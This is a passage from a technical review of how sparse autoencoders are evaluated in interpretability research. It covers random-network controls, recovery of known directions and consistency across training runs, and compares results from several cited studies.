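Another control trains the SAE in the same way, but on a randomised network. If the SAE finds equally good components in a network that has learned nothing, its score is weak evidence of what a trained network represents.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on the outputs of BiomedParse, a medical image model, for about 910,000 CT and MRI images. They repeated this with a copy of BiomedParse that had random weights. Across 32 SAE configurations per network, explained variance was 0.890 to 0.941 for the trained network and 0.587 to 0.915 for the random one, so some SAEs reconstructed the random network's outputs very well.

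The random network did far worse at classifying anatomy. Its SAEs had an AUC of 0.606 to 0.651. A classifier using the trained network's full output reached 0.907, and the best SAE retained 90% of that. We can't tell how much of the random network's shortfall comes from the network and how much from the SAE, because we don't have the corresponding figure for its full output. But the comparison shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when they contain little useful information about the task.

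Wesp and colleagues also scored how consistently each component responds to the same organs. Scores ranged from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random network, 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse and 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3. Of the two trained networks, only DINOv3 stayed clearly above the random range. BiomedParse's worst configurations did no better than random ones, although Wesp and colleagues describe the random network's scores as well below those of both trained networks.

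Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) got a different result for language models when they trained SAEs on transformers with random weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. According to *Decomposing Earth Embeddings*, these SAEs had interpretability scores about as high as those of SAEs trained on real language models.

The difference probably comes from what each test requires. A random transformer still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can learn a component for a single word, and a judge can easily predict where that component is active. Recognising an organ, however, requires combining many pixels in a way that a random network is unlikely to. A high automated interpretability score can therefore reflect properties the text had before the network processed it. PCA and ICA would need the same control, since they could also find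 single-word components.

### Recovering known directions

In Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial activations, described in the first section, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations well but missed over 90% of the true directions. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most frequently active. The rarest directions were active on about one sample in 300,000, so missing them added almost nothing to the squared error.

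SAEs can also miss directions when all of them are equally frequent. In a second version, where every direction was active on 0.625% of samples, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, but the BatchTopK SAE had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's strict limit on how many latents can be active on each sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

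TopK's advantage does not seem to carry over to real activations. On Gemma-2-2B, the frozen controls came roughly as close to the trained SAE with TopK as with the other designs.

Explained variance can also be a better guide than this test suggests. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on the artificial data that Chanin used, which has correlated and hierarchical directions. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest component, for SAEs with a target L0 of 20.

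| SAE | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

The two columns give the same ranking, with the Matryoshka SAE last, although it did best on most of SAEBench's tasks. Either artificial data of this kind differs from real activations in ways that matter, or an SAE can score well on the tasks without recovering the true directions. The available results don't show which explanation is right.

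### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE found the network's true components, separate training runs should find the same ones. Chanin cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that runs differing only in random seed shared just 30% or so of their components.

Reconstruction and consistency can rank SAEs in opposite orders. In the GPT-2 comparison by Choi and colleagues, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more of the variance than the ReLU SAE at the same width and L0 (98% against 87%), but its coefficients agreed less between training runs (a consistency of 0.64 against 0.86). This may be partly because the matching-pursuit SAE has many near-duplicate components, so a small difference in training could lead its search to pick a different one.

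Measuring consistency across runs can also identify some random dictionaries that probing does not. If a frozen decoder with 73,728 components on Gemma-2-2B gets new random directions in each run, a component's closest match in another run has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This test works only if the runs use different seeds, because the same seed produces the same frozen dictionary.

Changing the random seed leaves PCA's components unchanged, so PCA would get a perfect score on a test of consistency across seeds, even on meaningless data. Fitting each method to different samples of the data gives a fairer comparison. When Fel and colleagues did this, PCA was the least stable method.
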